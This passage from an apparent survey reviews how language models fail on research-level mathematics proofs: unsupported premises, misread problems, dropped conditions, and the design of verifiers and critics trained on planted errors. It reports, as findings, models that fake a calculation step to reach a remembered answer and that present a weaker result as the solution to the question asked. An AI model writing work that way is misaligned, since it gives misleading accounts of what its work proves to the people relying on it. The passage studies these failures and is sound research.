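*Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) is a small audit of how models word such claims. It started from First Proof's first batch, an earlier set of ten research questions. The mathematicians who posed those questions had published notes on how leading models failed, from which Banerjee and Bhattacharjee drew four kinds of failure: invented citations, unsupported premises, a silent switch to an easier problem, and local arguments that the model never checked for compatibility with each other. They then generated eight proofs on three of the questions with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller and weaker model than those in the original trial.

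Each of the eight proofs depended on at least one claim the model had not justified. The audit found no confirmed case of an invented citation, although an automatic search could not match six of the 22 references.

In the clearest example, the model had to determine whether two probability distributions from quantum field theory are equivalent, meaning that they assign probability zero to the same events. The correct answer is that they are not. In one attempt, the model claimed without proof or reference that the first distribution is equivalent to a simpler and better understood one, calling this "a fundamental result in constructive field theory". The claim is false in three dimensions, the case in question. The model's remaining steps followed correctly from this claim and led to the wrong answer.

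That is an explicit case, in which the wording presents the claim as common knowledge. Other proofs contained implicit ones. In another attempt at the same question, the model expanded a power of a shifted quantity as if it were ordinary algebra, although in this theory the shift changes certain correction terms. In an attempt at a different question, it applied a real theorem about a family of integrals to integrals with an additional factor, which the theorem doesn't cover and which was the whole point of the question. Neither passage contains a phrase like "it is well known", so a reader has to know the conditions of the theorem or formula to see that anything is missing.

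Banerjee and Bhattacharjee also built a detector that scans a proof for phrases such as "standard argument", "classical", "clearly" and "follows immediately". It then passes each sentence it finds, with about 300 characters of surrounding text, to a small language model. The model confirms a fault only if the claim is non-trivial, the argument depends on it, and the passage contains no proof or citation for it. The detector confirmed faults in five sentences from four of the eight proofs, and all five matched the manual audit. It missed the faults in the other four proofs, where the unsupported premises were implicit.

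The researchers estimate that a second pass comparing each named theorem's conditions with the situation in the proof would have caught three of the four. The check would not apply to the last one, the algebraic expansion, because it involves no named theorem.

These results are suggestive at best, because the sample is only eight proofs of three questions, and repeated attempts at the same question tend to fail in similar ways. The researchers chose questions whose published notes already pointed to invented citations or unsupported premises, and they did the manual audit themselves. The perfect record on flagged sentences is also weak evidence about false alarms, because none of the eight proofs was sound. A complete proof may contain "clearly" many times, and this test doesn't show how often the detector would flag those uses.

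The distinction between explicit and implicit claims is still useful. An editor can insert either kind by rewriting one step. If a model writes the edits, it may use the stock phrases, and a verifier trained on those edits could learn to react to the phrases instead of the missing support. Inserting an implicit claim takes more skill because the editor must find a theorem that almost applies. The edit may also conflict with later steps. For example, the model's false premise about the two distributions would conflict with the end of a correct proof, which shows that they are not equivalent.

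### Local arguments that do not fit together

The last of the four kinds, which Banerjee and Bhattacharjee call a local-to-global gap, comes from the notes on the first batch, not from their eight proofs. The question was about smoothing a surface made of flat pieces while preserving a geometric property. The model correctly showed that it could smooth the surface near every corner by moving each corner's neighbourhood into a standard position. But it never checked that these moves agreed where the neighbourhoods overlap, so it had not shown that the smoothed pieces formed one smooth surface.

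A Möbius band, made by giving a strip of paper a half-twist and gluing its ends together, shows why the check is necessary. On any small patch of the band, one can paint one face red and the other blue. This is true of every patch in a set that covers the band, but it doesn't follow that the whole band has a red face and a blue face, because colours carried once round the band come back reversed.

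A proof with this gap may contain no false sentence before the final conclusion, or none at all if the conclusion is true. A step verifier that examines the corners one at a time will find no error. It can catch the gap only at the sentence that moves from "near every corner" to "everywhere", and only if it checks what that sentence requires. A single-step edit could replace a compatibility check with an unsupported assertion that the pieces agree. The verifier would then have an explicit claim to check, whereas in the natural failure the solution never mentions compatibility.

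### Counts from a 2026 model

*Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports counts of reasoning defects by type for a more recent model, Nemotron 3 Super, whose weights are openly available. The model attempted each of the 30 problems in the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination 64 times and gave the correct final answer in 80% of the 1,920 attempts. A panel of four other AI models read the reasoning and agreed on 3,384 defects, which a language model then sorted into 56 types.

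| Type of defect | Count | Share of all defects |
|---|---|---|
| Long reasoning from an uncorrected false premise | 927 | 27.4% |
| Errors of computation and algebra, all types together | 476 | 14.1% |
| Incomplete case analysis or checking | 130 | 3.8% |
| Unproven assumption treated as established | 122 | 3.6% |
| Unjustified claim about structure or completeness | 60 | 1.8% |
| Missing case or region | 48 | 1.4% |
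| Answer asserted without a derivation | 23 | 0.7% |
| Incomplete list of valid configurations | 13 | 0.4% |

The last six rows describe missing support or missing cases and together account for 396 defects, about 12% of the total. That share is far lower than in the proof audits, where such faults dominated, but the task was different. The examination asks for a number and gives no credit for justification. The panel also read the model's full working, which averaged 13,000 tokens (roughly word fragments) per attempt and included abandoned ideas and text that broke off before the end. These results don't show that newer models leave fewer gaps when asked for a proof.

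In one of the defects, the model reaches a true conclusion with an incomplete argument. The problem defines a "cousin" of a set S of whole numbers as a set T that shares no elements with S and whose members can be paired with those of S so that the numbers in each pair differ by 1. The model needed to show that S and T can be paired in only one way. It checked that no two elements of S could exchange partners and declared the pairing unique, without considering whether three or more could exchange partners in a cycle.

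The missing step is that the smallest number in the two sets can only be paired with the number just above it, so that pair can be removed and the same reasoning repeated. The panel rated the gap as major, its second-highest grade, although the statement was true and one more line completes the argument.

Wang and colleagues warn that these labels are the panel's judgements and that nobody verified the descriptions of the defects. They also built the list of types in a single run, and a second run could produce different types and counts.

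### How far the categories can be trusted

The labels in the study by Guo and colleagues need similar caution. People mostly agreed with the judge's pass-or-fail verdicts on 240 proofs (correlation 0.88), but they did not check the error types. Two of the published examples show how an error type can be wrong even when the proof deserves to fail.

In the first, two points with whole-number coordinates x₁ < x₂ lie on the curve y = x² + bx − 1/4, to the left of its axis of symmetry at x = −b/2. DeepSeek-R1's proof depends on the claim that x₁ + x₂ is less than −b − 1, for which it offers little more than the remark that x₁ and x₂ are distinct whole numbers. The published explanation calls the inference false and tests it with x₁ = x₂ = 3. The problem rules that out, because x₁ must be smaller than x₂. Since both are whole numbers, x₁ is at most x₂ − 1, and therefore

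x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2x₂ − 1 < −b − 1.

The claim is true and lacks one line of support. The study nevertheless lists it as a logical violation.

In the second example, by contrast, the study reports an omission, but the actual fault is a false statement. The task is to prove an inequality between integrals of two functions f and g, both with values between 0 and 1. The model tries to show that f(g(x)) ≤ f(x) + g(x) for every x, and treats the cases g(x) ≤ x and g(x) > x separately. The study labels this a wrong division into cases and an incomplete proof, on the grounds that g might lie above x in some places and below it in others. But the model chooses the case separately at each x, so the two cases cover every possibility. The error is in the second case, where the model claims that f(x) + g(x) is at least 1, which is false whenever both values are small.

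One missing justification is classified as a logical error, and one false statement as an omission. Two examples can't show how common such misclassifications are, but they are reason enough not to read much into small differences between the shares.

Even careful human graders cannot always distinguish the types. Jiang and colleagues say that their four categories overlap and that applying them takes an expert's understanding of the problem. For instance, they distinguish a gap from "no progression" by asking whether the model achieved anything substantial before it skipped the difficulty. In one proof, DeepSeek-R1 cited a "theorem" that was equivalent to the statement it had to prove. This counted as "no progression", but the same sentence would have been a gap if the model had first achieved something substantial.

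Graders also have to decide how much detail a proof needs. Guo and colleagues give an example in which they think their judge required too much. The problem was to prove the test for divisibility by 11 that uses the alternating sum of a number's digits, and its statement explained how to add and subtract remainders. The model's proof started from the fact that 10 leaves the same remainder as −1 on division by 11, then took powers of both sides. The judge called the proof incomplete because the rule for powers was not in the problem statement. The researchers disagreed because the rule is standard and the problem didn't forbid it.

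Replacing the judge changed the pass rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 32.5% of o3's proofs, DeepSeek-R1 passed 46.5%, and Doubao passed 63.5%. The ranking of the ten models stayed largely the same, so comparisons between models are more reliable than estimates of how many proofs are incomplete.

Clear rules seem to help judges grade proofs consistently. For the Open Proof Corpus, Dekoninck and colleagues wrote instructions on which omissions a correct proof may contain, and revised them after a trial on about 300 proofs. Two judges grading the same proof agreed 90.4% of the time. Most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, which better instructions could not have prevented. The verdicts are therefore fairly reliable, but they reflect one agreed standard of detail, and a stricter standard would fail more proofs.

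The choice of problems also affects the rates. Guo and colleagues left out problems whose solutions were easy to see. Dekoninck and colleagues aimed for problems that models would solve about half the time, and added harder ones when the models did too well. In their main collection, the best model's success rate was 92% on the Irish olympiad but 18% on problems shortlisted for the international one. Abouzaid and colleagues tried their candidate problems on several strong models beforehand, and those models solved none of the ten in the final set. All these collections tested models near the limit of what they could do at the time, so their failure rates would overstate the number of gaps in everyday solutions. The mix of faults may depend less on difficulty. Guo and colleagues sorted their problems into four difficulty levels, and the same four error types dominated at every level.

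## Misread problems and dropped conditions in model-written solutions

Most of the faulty proofs in those audits addressed the right statement but failed to prove it. A model can also give a correct proof of a different statement from the one it was asked to prove. Misunderstandings were already common in the early audits of school word problems, but there they produced wrong numbers that anyone could check against the answer key. An open research problem has no answer key, so someone has to read the solution to determine which question it answers.

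### Seven hundred Erdős problems

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects problems posed by Paul Erdős and marks each one as open or solved. In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues gave the 700 problems then marked open to Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent built on the Gemini model (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026). Aletheia checks its own solutions in ordinary language, and 212 passed. Mathematicians set aside 12 as ambiguous and graded the other 200.

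| Verdict | Solutions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but not for the problem Erdős intended | 50 | 25.0% |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

So 63 solutions were technically correct, and 50 of those (79%) answered a different question, often a trivial one.

A solution counted as technically correct if its mathematics was valid under some reading of the statement. To count as "meaningfully correct", it also had to address what Erdős had meant, either with its own argument or by pointing to a published solution, as five of the 13 did. Mathematicians who were mostly not specialists first cut the pool to 27, accepting some noise in exchange for speed, and specialists then examined those. At least 36 of the 63 technically correct solutions were therefore apparently eliminated in the quick first round, so the exact figure of 50 should be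 treated with some caution.

The team spent the most time checking whether each solution addressed the intended problem and whether someone had already published it. The number of meaningful solutions fell substantially during this stage, and it fell again after outside experts saw the results.

If the intended version of a problem is hard and a loose reading makes it easy, a correct solution is much more likely to solve the easy version than the intended one. Misreadings are therefore more common among correct solutions than among all solutions, so the figure of four in five should not be taken as the rate at which Aletheia misreads problems.

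Not all 50 were the model's fault. Some of the statements were wrong because the website or Erdős had left something out. More often, a technical term had several accepted meanings. The researchers give "convolution" as an example. The additive convolution of f and g at 6 adds up f(a)g(b) over pairs of positive whole numbers with a + b = 6, while the Dirichlet convolution uses pairs with a × b = 6. If f and g always equal 1, the first gives 5 and the second gives 4. Bloom's site explains its conventions, but nobody had given them to Aletheia. A mathematician working from the same text might have chosen the same meaning. Feng and colleagues don't break the 50 down by cause, so it is unknown how many the model itself misread.

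### A condition that Erdős left out

Problem 75 shows how a sound solution can miss the intended problem without the solver being at fault. The problem is about graphs, which are sets of points with links between some of them. A graph's chromatic number is the smallest number of colours needed to give linked points different colours. In the stronger of the two versions Erdős posed, the question is whether a graph can have chromatic number ℵ₁ even though any n of its points include at least some fixed fraction of n with no links among them. Here ℵ₁ is the smallest infinity larger than that of the whole numbers.

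Another internal Google model answered yes. It took a very large ordered set, made a point of every pair (x, y) with x before y, and linked each (x, y) to every (y, z). Given any n of these points, we can assign each element of the set to group A or group B by coin toss and keep only the pairs whose first element is in A and whose second is in B. Each pair is kept with probability 1/4, so some assignment keeps at least n/4 pairs. No two of the kept pairs are linked, because the element they shared would have to be in both groups.

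In the rest of the proof, the model argues that the graph needs ℵ₁ colours, but one step is invalid. The researchers repaired it by assuming the continuum hypothesis, a standard extra assumption about infinite sets. With that repair, the solution is correct for the problem on the website.

The intended problem also requires the graph to have only ℵ₁ points. The model's graph has more, and shrinking it doesn't help, because a colouring argument in the same proof implies that a graph of this type with only ℵ₁ points needs at most countably many colours. The construction therefore fails completely once the missing condition is restored.

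The website had accurately copied the problem from a 1995 paper in which Erdős misstated it. He had stated it correctly in a 1982 paper and in another from 1995. The team learned of the discrepancy only by consulting outside experts. Given only the posted problem, a verifier that compared every step of the repaired proof with it would have correctly found no fault.

### Problem 728, where the meaning had to be settled

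Unlike problem 75, which had a correct version to go back to, problem 728 had no agreed version when a model first solved it. The problem asks how large the gap a + b − n can be if a!b! divides n!(a + b − n)!, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. Without further restrictions the answer is trivial, because if a = n, both expressions equal n!b!, so the division works and the gap is b, which can be arbitrarily large. Requiring a and b to be at most (1 − ε)n, for some fixed ε above 0, rules this out. But the statement on the website was vague, and it was unclear what Erdős had intended.

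Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, recounts what followed. On 4 January 2026 Kevin Barreto announced a proof written in Lean by Aristotle, a system made by the company Harmonic, from an informal argument by GPT-5.2 Pro. It settled one version of the problem. Contributors to the website's forum discussed what the problem ought to mean, agreed on a version, and classed the proof as a partial result. The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be strengthened to cover the agreed version. It could, and Aristotle produced a second Lean proof on 6 January. That proof shows that for any constants 0 < C₁ < C₂ and 0 < ε < 1/2, infinitely many triples satisfy the divisibility condition with a and b between εn and (1 − ε)n and with

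C₁ log n < a + b − n < C₂ log n.

Forum members decided only whether the first proof answered the problem, which they could not have done by checking its steps. Their discussion did not change the proof's validity. It would also be unfair to say the model misread the problem, since there was no settled reading at the time.

### When the question was clear

The ten research questions in First Proof's first batch, mentioned earlier, give better evidence of models departing from a clear statement, because the mathematicians who wrote them could say what they had meant. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) tried the questions on Gemini 3.0 Deep Think and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro in February 2026. They had kept only questions that models could restate in their own words in earlier tests, so obscure wording does not explain what went wrong very well.

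Lauren Williams contributed Question 3, about Markov chains. A Markov chain is a random process that jumps between states with fixed probabilities, and its stationary distribution gives the share of time it spends in each state over a long run. Williams specified the shares using "interpolation polynomials" and asked for a chain with those shares. The chain had to be nontrivial, meaning its jump probabilities had to be described without using those polynomials.

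That condition is needed because a standard method, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, produces a chain for any distribution. Suppose the target shares are 0.8 for state X and 0.2 for state Y. The process always jumps from Y to X, and it jumps from X to Y with probability 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. The flows in the two directions are equal, since 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 × 1, so the chain has the target shares. But we calculated the 0.25 from those shares, so the chain does not explain them.

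The models' best solutions used this recipe. Sometimes a model replaced the polynomials with an equivalent formula, which Williams treated as a slight variant of the same trivial answer. A verifier that only searched for the forbidden polynomials would have accepted this variant.

Another common response changed the problem by replacing the interpolation polynomials with the simpler, ordinary ASEP and Macdonald polynomials, for which Williams and two co-authors had already published a suitable chain. The two families look alike. With two variables, for example, one of the basic expressions in Williams's solution is x₁ + x₂ − 1 − 1/t, and its ordinary counterpart is x₁ + x₂. Williams's answer runs the published chain as one stage and then adds another to deal with the difference, so the substitution removed the new part of the problem.

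Some attempts at Question 2, by Paul Nelson, lost a condition by changing the order of two phrases. The question was whether a single function W has a certain property for every representation π of a given type (what a representation is doesn't matter here).

Asked: there is a W such that, for every π, the property holds.

Answered: for every π, there is a W such that the property holds.

The difference is like that between a master key and a separate key for each door. Nelson calls the condition critical because without it the problem is much easier and has a well-known solution. In some of these attempts, but not all, the model wrote that it had solved a weaker problem. Such an attempt is an honest partial result, and a verifier should treat it differently from one that presents the weaker result as the answer.

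These are the question writers' comments on a small number of trials, and they don't report how often each substitution occurred.

### Two easier problems in ProofCouncil's output

In *ProofCouncil*, Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues (2026) describe one of the systems that took part in First Proof's second batch. They also ran it on 30 open problems collected from researchers, most of them at ETH Zurich, and had feedback on 21 outputs when they published. The researchers found that two outputs correctly solved easier versions of the stated problems. They judged five others to be complete solutions and two to be promising but not fully verified. Another eight contained partial progress, and four had no apparent errors but made little headway.

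No reviewer reported a false proof among the outputs presented as solutions to the stated problem. So in this small sample, the system misread problems more often than it gave false proofs as solutions. Misstated problems are a less likely explanation for these misreadings than they were for the Erdős collection, because a model had screened each problem for missing information and the team had corrected the wording with the submitting researcher where necessary. They are still a possible explanation, since some readings that seem perverse to a specialist are consistent with the text.

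ProofCouncil used critics to look for such faults. One copy of GPT-5.5 Pro wrote the proof, another criticised it over several rounds, and a fresh copy with no memory of the earlier rounds had to approve the result. The fresh copy helped catch gaps. On one First Proof problem, it rejected all seven versions that the first critic had accepted, and the human referees later agreed that the solution was incomplete. Schmitt and colleagues think the fresh copy is unlikely to catch misreadings, because it shares the understanding of the problem held by the copy that wrote the proof. Clearing its memory doesn't change how it interprets a sentence. They say that detecting misreadings currently takes an expert who knows the intended meaning.

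### Familiar problems with a condition changed

Controlled experiments can remove the uncertainty about intent. Researchers change a condition in a well-known problem so that the answer changes, then check whether the model solves the new problem or the old one.

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, built 84 such problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and the hardest level of the MATH500 problem set. A language model proposed five changes to each of 220 original problems. Another model filtered out changes that made the problem contradictory or unsolvable, or that left its answer unchanged, and a person with mathematical training checked the rest. The researchers also wrote 80 puzzles by altering famous ones so that the solution became trivial.

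They tested Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, most thoroughly. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Setting | AIME, changed | AIME, original | MATH500, changed | MATH500, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal reasoning | 29.6 | 72.8 | 30.6 | 85.5 |
| Best of three added hints | 42.6 | 75.7 | 40.5 | 85.5 |
| Reasoning cut short early | 51.5 | 28.7 | 42.0 | 68.0 |

The hints told the model that the problem contained no typing errors and that it must follow the conditions as given. They helped, but left a large gap. Cutting the reasoning short helped more on the changed problems but seriously hurt performance on the originals. Because there were only 34 changed AIME problems, each of these AIME figures has a margin of error of several points.

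A lower score on a changed problem doesn't prove that the model answered the original, since the change may have made the mathematics harder. The puzzles are more convincing because they require almost no mathematics. One alters Fibonacci's problem about breeding rabbits by making the first pair permanently infertile, so that the population never grows. A reasoning model rejected this as too trivial, treated the infertility as temporary, and produced the usual Fibonacci numbers. Another puzzle included an explicit statement that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, but a model treated the statement as a typing error. Across all the puzzles, Qwen3-32B got 37.2% right with its reasoning mode on and 67.7% with it off.

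Wrong answers rarely came from failing to notice the condition. A language model read the first 15 paragraphs of each response and judged that 96.3% of Qwen3-32B's long responses to the puzzles had identified the problem's conditions, yet most of these still ended in a wrong answer. A verifier therefore can't assume that a solution respects a condition just because it restates that condition at the start.

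Other experiments changed problems in different ways and found similar results. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) subtly altered elementary-school problems and found that scores fell by more than 50% on average, and often by more than 60% for the best models of the time. Telling the models that the problem was correct as written recovered some of the loss but generally lowered their scores on the original problems. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) took 279 of the hardest problems from the collection that MATH500 is drawn from and made two versions of each, one with a small change as a control and one with a larger change that required a different approach. Every model did worse after the larger change, and many of the errors came from using a memorised technique without checking that it still applied.

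The most direct test is to change a problem and check whether the model still gives the original answer. *ReverseMath* (2026) rewrote problems to ask for a different quantity and counted how often this happened. In one example the original answer was 20 and the new one was −1. The model correctly calculated 100 − 101 = −1, wrote that a number of feet cannot be negative, and then wrote 100 − |−1| = 20. The correct result of that last calculation is 99, and the false step apparently served only to reach the remembered answer. Models gave the original answer less often on newer test sets, which they are less likely to have seen in training. *MatheMagic* (2025) found a similar tendency when it gave models examples of arithmetic with altered rules. Larger models began to adapt as the number of examples grew, but they still gave the ordinary answer more often than chance would explain.

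The effect was still present in mid-2026. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) compared classic probability problems with disguised versions and measured an average fall in performance of over 20%. Much of that fall is weak evidence of dropped conditions, because a disguise can change the wording without changing the problem. A variant of the Monty Hall problem, in which switching is wrong, is more relevant. In the original, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another that hides no prize, and the contestant does better to switch. Several models still recommended switching in the variant.

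All of these experiments use problems that closely resemble a famous one, where models are most likely to solve the famous problem instead. They show that this failure occurs and suggest a plausible cause, but they can't show how often it happens in ordinary use. The cause fits Question 3 of First Proof, where the models replaced an unsolved problem with a closely related one that had a published solution.

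### What a formal proof certifies

A formal proof doesn't rule out a misread problem, because Lean's guarantee covers only the statement as written in Lean, which can omit a condition just as it can omit a case. In their survey *From Solvers to Research*, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) separate checking the proof from checking its statement. The checker establishes that the formal statement follows from the stated axioms and definitions. What they call semantic review is needed to judge whether that statement means the same as the original problem. A translation that changes the problem's meaning can still pass every automatic test and even be provable.

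The rectangle problem shows how little it takes. Suppose the formal version reads:

Among positive whole numbers a and b with a + b = 10, the largest value of ab is 25.

This is true, and Lean would accept a proof of it. But the translator has left out a ≠ b, the condition that the rectangle is not a square, and with that condition the answer is 24. The result is version C with a machine-checked proof. The proof can't reveal the omission because the missing condition was never part of the statement being proved.

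Software can help compare the two statements. The survey describes FormalAlign, a model trained to score how well a formal statement matches its source, but notes that a high score doesn't establish that they are equivalent. Taking the statement from an existing collection, as Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did, doesn't guarantee that it was right. The error in problem 75 would have occurred before any translation started, and the first proof of problem 728 was valid in Lean but settled only one version of the problem. Feng and colleagues therefore say that an expert must still judge whether a formally verified proof addresses the intended problem.

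### What a step verifier has to compare

A step verifier can also miss these errors if it checks only whether each step is true and follows from the steps before it. In the Metropolis–Hastings answer to Question 3, the fault is in the model's definition of the jump probabilities. The definition isn't false, and everything after it can be sound. It is a fault only because Williams had ruled it out. In the answer with the wrong polynomials, the fault is in the line that introduces them. In Question 2, choosing W to suit a given π is legitimate, and the first false statement may be the closing claim that the proof is complete.

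The verifier therefore has to compare each step with the original problem, and the final claim most carefully. This works only if the verifier reads the problem correctly, and having the full statement, as ProofCouncil's critic did, doesn't guarantee that. A model that reverts to the familiar problem while solving an altered version may also do so while checking a solution, but this is a guess, because the altered-problem experiments tested models as solvers. If the fault is in the statement itself, or in a convention recorded elsewhere, the verifier needs more than the problem and the solution.

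The altered problems also suggest a way to plant a misreading, which is to change the question and leave a correct solution as it is. For example, a correct solution to "what is the largest area of a rectangle with integer sides and perimeter 20?" becomes version C when "and is not a square" is added to the problem. Unlike a single-step attempt at version C, this creates no contradiction between neighbouring steps. The collection made by Jang and colleagues already has the material needed, because it pairs each original problem and solution with a changed problem. However, this method isn't a single-step edit, and someone would still have to decide which step to label as faulty. For version C the natural choice is the step that puts the largest area at a = 5, which was correct until the question changed.

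## Critics trained on planted errors

Researchers who train critics on planted errors usually rewrite a step of the solution and leave the question unchanged. Which edits they keep and what they tell the critic to count as an error partly determine what it can learn. For SPC, a critic from 2025, Chen and colleagues published their prompts and their rule for selecting edits, which show both choices.

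### How SPC makes its errors

Chen and colleagues trained two copies of one language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to play against each other. The generator turns correct steps into wrong ones, and the critic judges steps. The game works like this:

1. A third model, the solver, writes solutions to a problem. The researchers take one that reaches the correct answer and cut it off after a randomly chosen step.
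2. The generator reads the problem and the partial solution, picks one of five error types, and rewrites the last step.
3. The solver finishes the solution several times from the original step and several times from the rewritten one. The rewritten step counts as an error only if at least 75% of the attempts from the original step reach the right answer and none of the attempts from the rewritten step do.
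4. The critic reads the problem, the earlier steps and the rewritten step, writes a short analysis, and gives a verdict. If it catches the error, it earns a reward of 1 and the generator earns −1. If it misses the error, the rewards are reversed.

The critic also has to judge correct steps, so it can't win by rejecting everything.

The generator and the critic were both first trained on data built from PRM800K. This dataset contains many pairs of steps, one right and one wrong, that continue the same partial solution. GPT-4 described how to get from the right step to the wrong one, and the generator was trained on about 13,000 of these examples. The wrong steps came from models that were trying to solve the problem, so the generator began by imitating natural errors. The critic was first trained on about 21,800 critiques of PRM800K steps, all with verdicts that matched the human labels.

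The five error types are logical errors, calculation errors, misunderstood conditions, incorrect rules or formulas, and incorrect approaches. The generator's prompt gives examples of each. The examples of misunderstood conditions include using an incomplete condition and misinterpreting what the problem requires. The prompt classes an incomplete list of factors as a logical error and an incomplete solution as an incorrect approach. It therefore allows the generator to plant dropped conditions, misreadings and some omissions, but the study doesn't report how often the generator used each type.

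### Which edits survive the filter

Only edits that pass the continuation test in step 3 reach the critic. Suppose the researchers cut off the rectangle solution after step 2, and the generator replaces that step with "The square, with a = 5, is not allowed, so the largest area is 24." Because SPC discards the later steps, this single replacement produces version A, which skips the justification. But nearly every continuation from version A will reach 24, so the edit will fail the test and be discarded.

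For version C, the dropped condition, the researchers would cut the solution off after step 4, and the generator would rewrite that step as "The area is largest at a = 5." If every attempt by the solver to finish the solution gives an area of 25, the filter keeps the edit. But the solver's input still includes the problem, so if even one attempt rejects a = 5 because it gives a square, and switches to 4 × 6, the success rate is above zero and the filter discards the edit.

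The table applies the rule to invented but plausible results from eight attempts, assuming that the original step passed its own test.

| Rewritten step | Attempts that reach 24 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Version A: "a = 5 is not allowed, so the largest area is 24" | 8 | Discarded |
| True but unproved: "For a fixed perimeter, the area shrinks as a rectangle gets further from a square" | 7 | Discarded |
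| List cut short: "For a = 1, 2 and 3 the areas are 9, 16 and 21, so the largest is 21" | 0 | Kept |
| Version C, and the solver never notices | 0 | Kept |
| Version C, and the solver notices once | 1 | Discarded |

An omission can survive if it leads to a wrong answer, but an unjustified leap to a true conclusion almost never can, because a true statement seldom stops the solver from reaching the right answer.

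Whether a dropped condition passes the filter depends on the solver. If each attempt independently recovers with probability r, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. With eight attempts, an edit has a 43% chance of passing if the solver recovers 10% of the time, but only a 6% chance if it recovers 30% of the time. The filter therefore favours conditions that the solver itself tends to miss. These may well be the most useful to train on, but a stronger solver would leave fewer of them.

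The filter also affects what the generator learns to write. In each round, 2,000 of the generator's 6,000 training examples were rewritten steps that had failed to derail the solver, and the generator received a negative reward for them. Training therefore pushed it away from unsupported but true claims. Over two rounds, the share of its edits that derailed a Qwen2.5-7B solver rose from 21.5% to 33.6%. When Chen and colleagues ran the training separately without the penalty, the share was 12.1%.

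The filter is justified because a generator asked to write a wrong step sometimes writes a correct one, and without a check the critic would lose points for accepting it. Using a language model as the judge instead would introduce its own biases. Requiring a success rate of zero removes most harmless edits, so the labels are fairly reliable, but only for errors that change the final answer.

A filter can examine the step itself instead of its consequences. In Chi and Wang's logic puzzles, one type of planted error applies a rule before the solution has established a fact that the rule requires. In one example, the faulty version of a seven-step proof omits the fourth step, which establishes such a fact, but all its remaining conclusions match the correct proof. A continuation test would probably discard this example because the final conclusion is still right. Chi and Wang can keep it because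 their symbolic system records which facts each rule requires. But ordinary written mathematics has no such record, and errors of this type make up only 4.3% of their 20,000 training examples.

### When an incomplete solution is not an error

SPC's prompts treat incompleteness in two ways. The generator may plant an "incomplete solution" as an error. But to prepare the critic's first training examples, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o condense a reasoning model's long critiques, and they told it that the partial solution might be incomplete, that this "is not an error type", and that only the correctness of the last step mattered.

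This is sensible because the critic always reads a solution that has been cut off somewhere. After step 2 of the rectangle solution, the solution has not yet ruled out the square or given an area. A critic that counted this unfinished work as an error would reject almost every sound step.

The instruction makes sense for work that is still to come, but not for work that should already have been done. For example, version B concludes that 24 is the largest area after covering only the cases a = 1 to 4, and the other cases should have come before that conclusion. The wording doesn't distinguish the two situations, so GPT-4o could have removed a legitimate complaint about a missing case while condensing a critique.

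The possible damage is limited because the critic's own prompt doesn't include the instruction, and because the critiques had to agree with the PRM800K labels, which count poor explanations and missing cases as faults. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the instruction made the critic more tolerant of gaps.

### Results on natural errors

Chen and colleagues tested the critic on errors that models had made on their own. They took equal numbers of sound and faulty steps from each test set and removed everything after the step under review. The scores below are percentages, and their averages cannot be compared with the F1 scores that other studies report for the same solutions. DeltaBench consists of long solutions by reasoning models.

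| Test set | Measure | Before self-play | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | Average of the two recalls | 70.8 | 76.8 | 77.7 |
| PRM800K | Recall on sound steps | 67.8 | 59.4 | 74.8 |
| PRM800K | Error recall | 74.2 | 86.1 | 76.9 |
| DeltaBench | Recall on sound steps | 45.9 | 68.4 | 68.2 |
| DeltaBench | Error recall | 64.0 | 49.3 | 52.8 |

The ProcessBench result is the best evidence that training on planted errors helps with natural ones. The critic improved on all four groups of problems, from grade-school exercises to olympiad questions. It also outscored a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model of the same size, which scored 75.2 without special training.

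The results on DeltaBench are less favourable. The overall balance improved because the critic had been rejecting more than half of the sound steps, but it became worse at catching errors. Out of 771 sound and 771 faulty steps, it accepted about 170 more sound ones after two rounds and caught about 85 fewer faulty ones. Most of the final gain on PRM800K also came from sound steps. The study gives only the average for ProcessBench, so it is unclear whether the critic learned to recognise more errors there or to raise fewer false alarms.

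Part of the movement probably comes from a change in how readily the critic objects. On PRM800K it became much stricter after the first round and more lenient after the second. Changes in strictness can't explain all of the movement, because the average of the two recalls rose on all three test sets.

These scores don't show how the critic handles omissions or misreadings, because Chen and colleagues didn't break them down by type of failure. The critic could have improved only on calculation errors and wrong formulas and still produced the same averages. In the one published comparison of critiques from before and after self-play, the error is a false statement that two expressions don't match, rather than a gap in the reasoning.

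Hiding the later steps removes inconsistencies with the edited step that can reveal the edit, but some failures become visible only at the end of a solution. For example, if a solution gives the sides of a rectangle instead of its area, the test captures this failure only if the researchers happened to select the final step.

Before the critic saw any planted errors, it had learned from natural errors labelled by humans, including steps that annotators had rejected for poor explanation. If the final critic does catch unjustified leaps, it may have learned to do so from those labels. Self-play accounts for the change from 70.8 to 77.7, but the study has no critic trained only on planted errors, and none given the same amount of extra training on natural errors.

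Chen and colleagues also had solvers rewrite any step that the critic rejected. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and a majority vote over five solutions, the score on the 2024 AIME rose from five problems (16.7%) to seven (23.3%). Because the AIME gives no credit for justification, this result provides little evidence about gaps in reasoning.

### CriticGPT and errors in one place

Training critics on planted errors had already worked for computer code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI built CriticGPT. Contractors added subtle bugs to code written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. OpenAI also asked them to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The same contractors then ranked several critiques of the edited code, and OpenAI trained CriticGPT to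 write the kind of critique they preferred.

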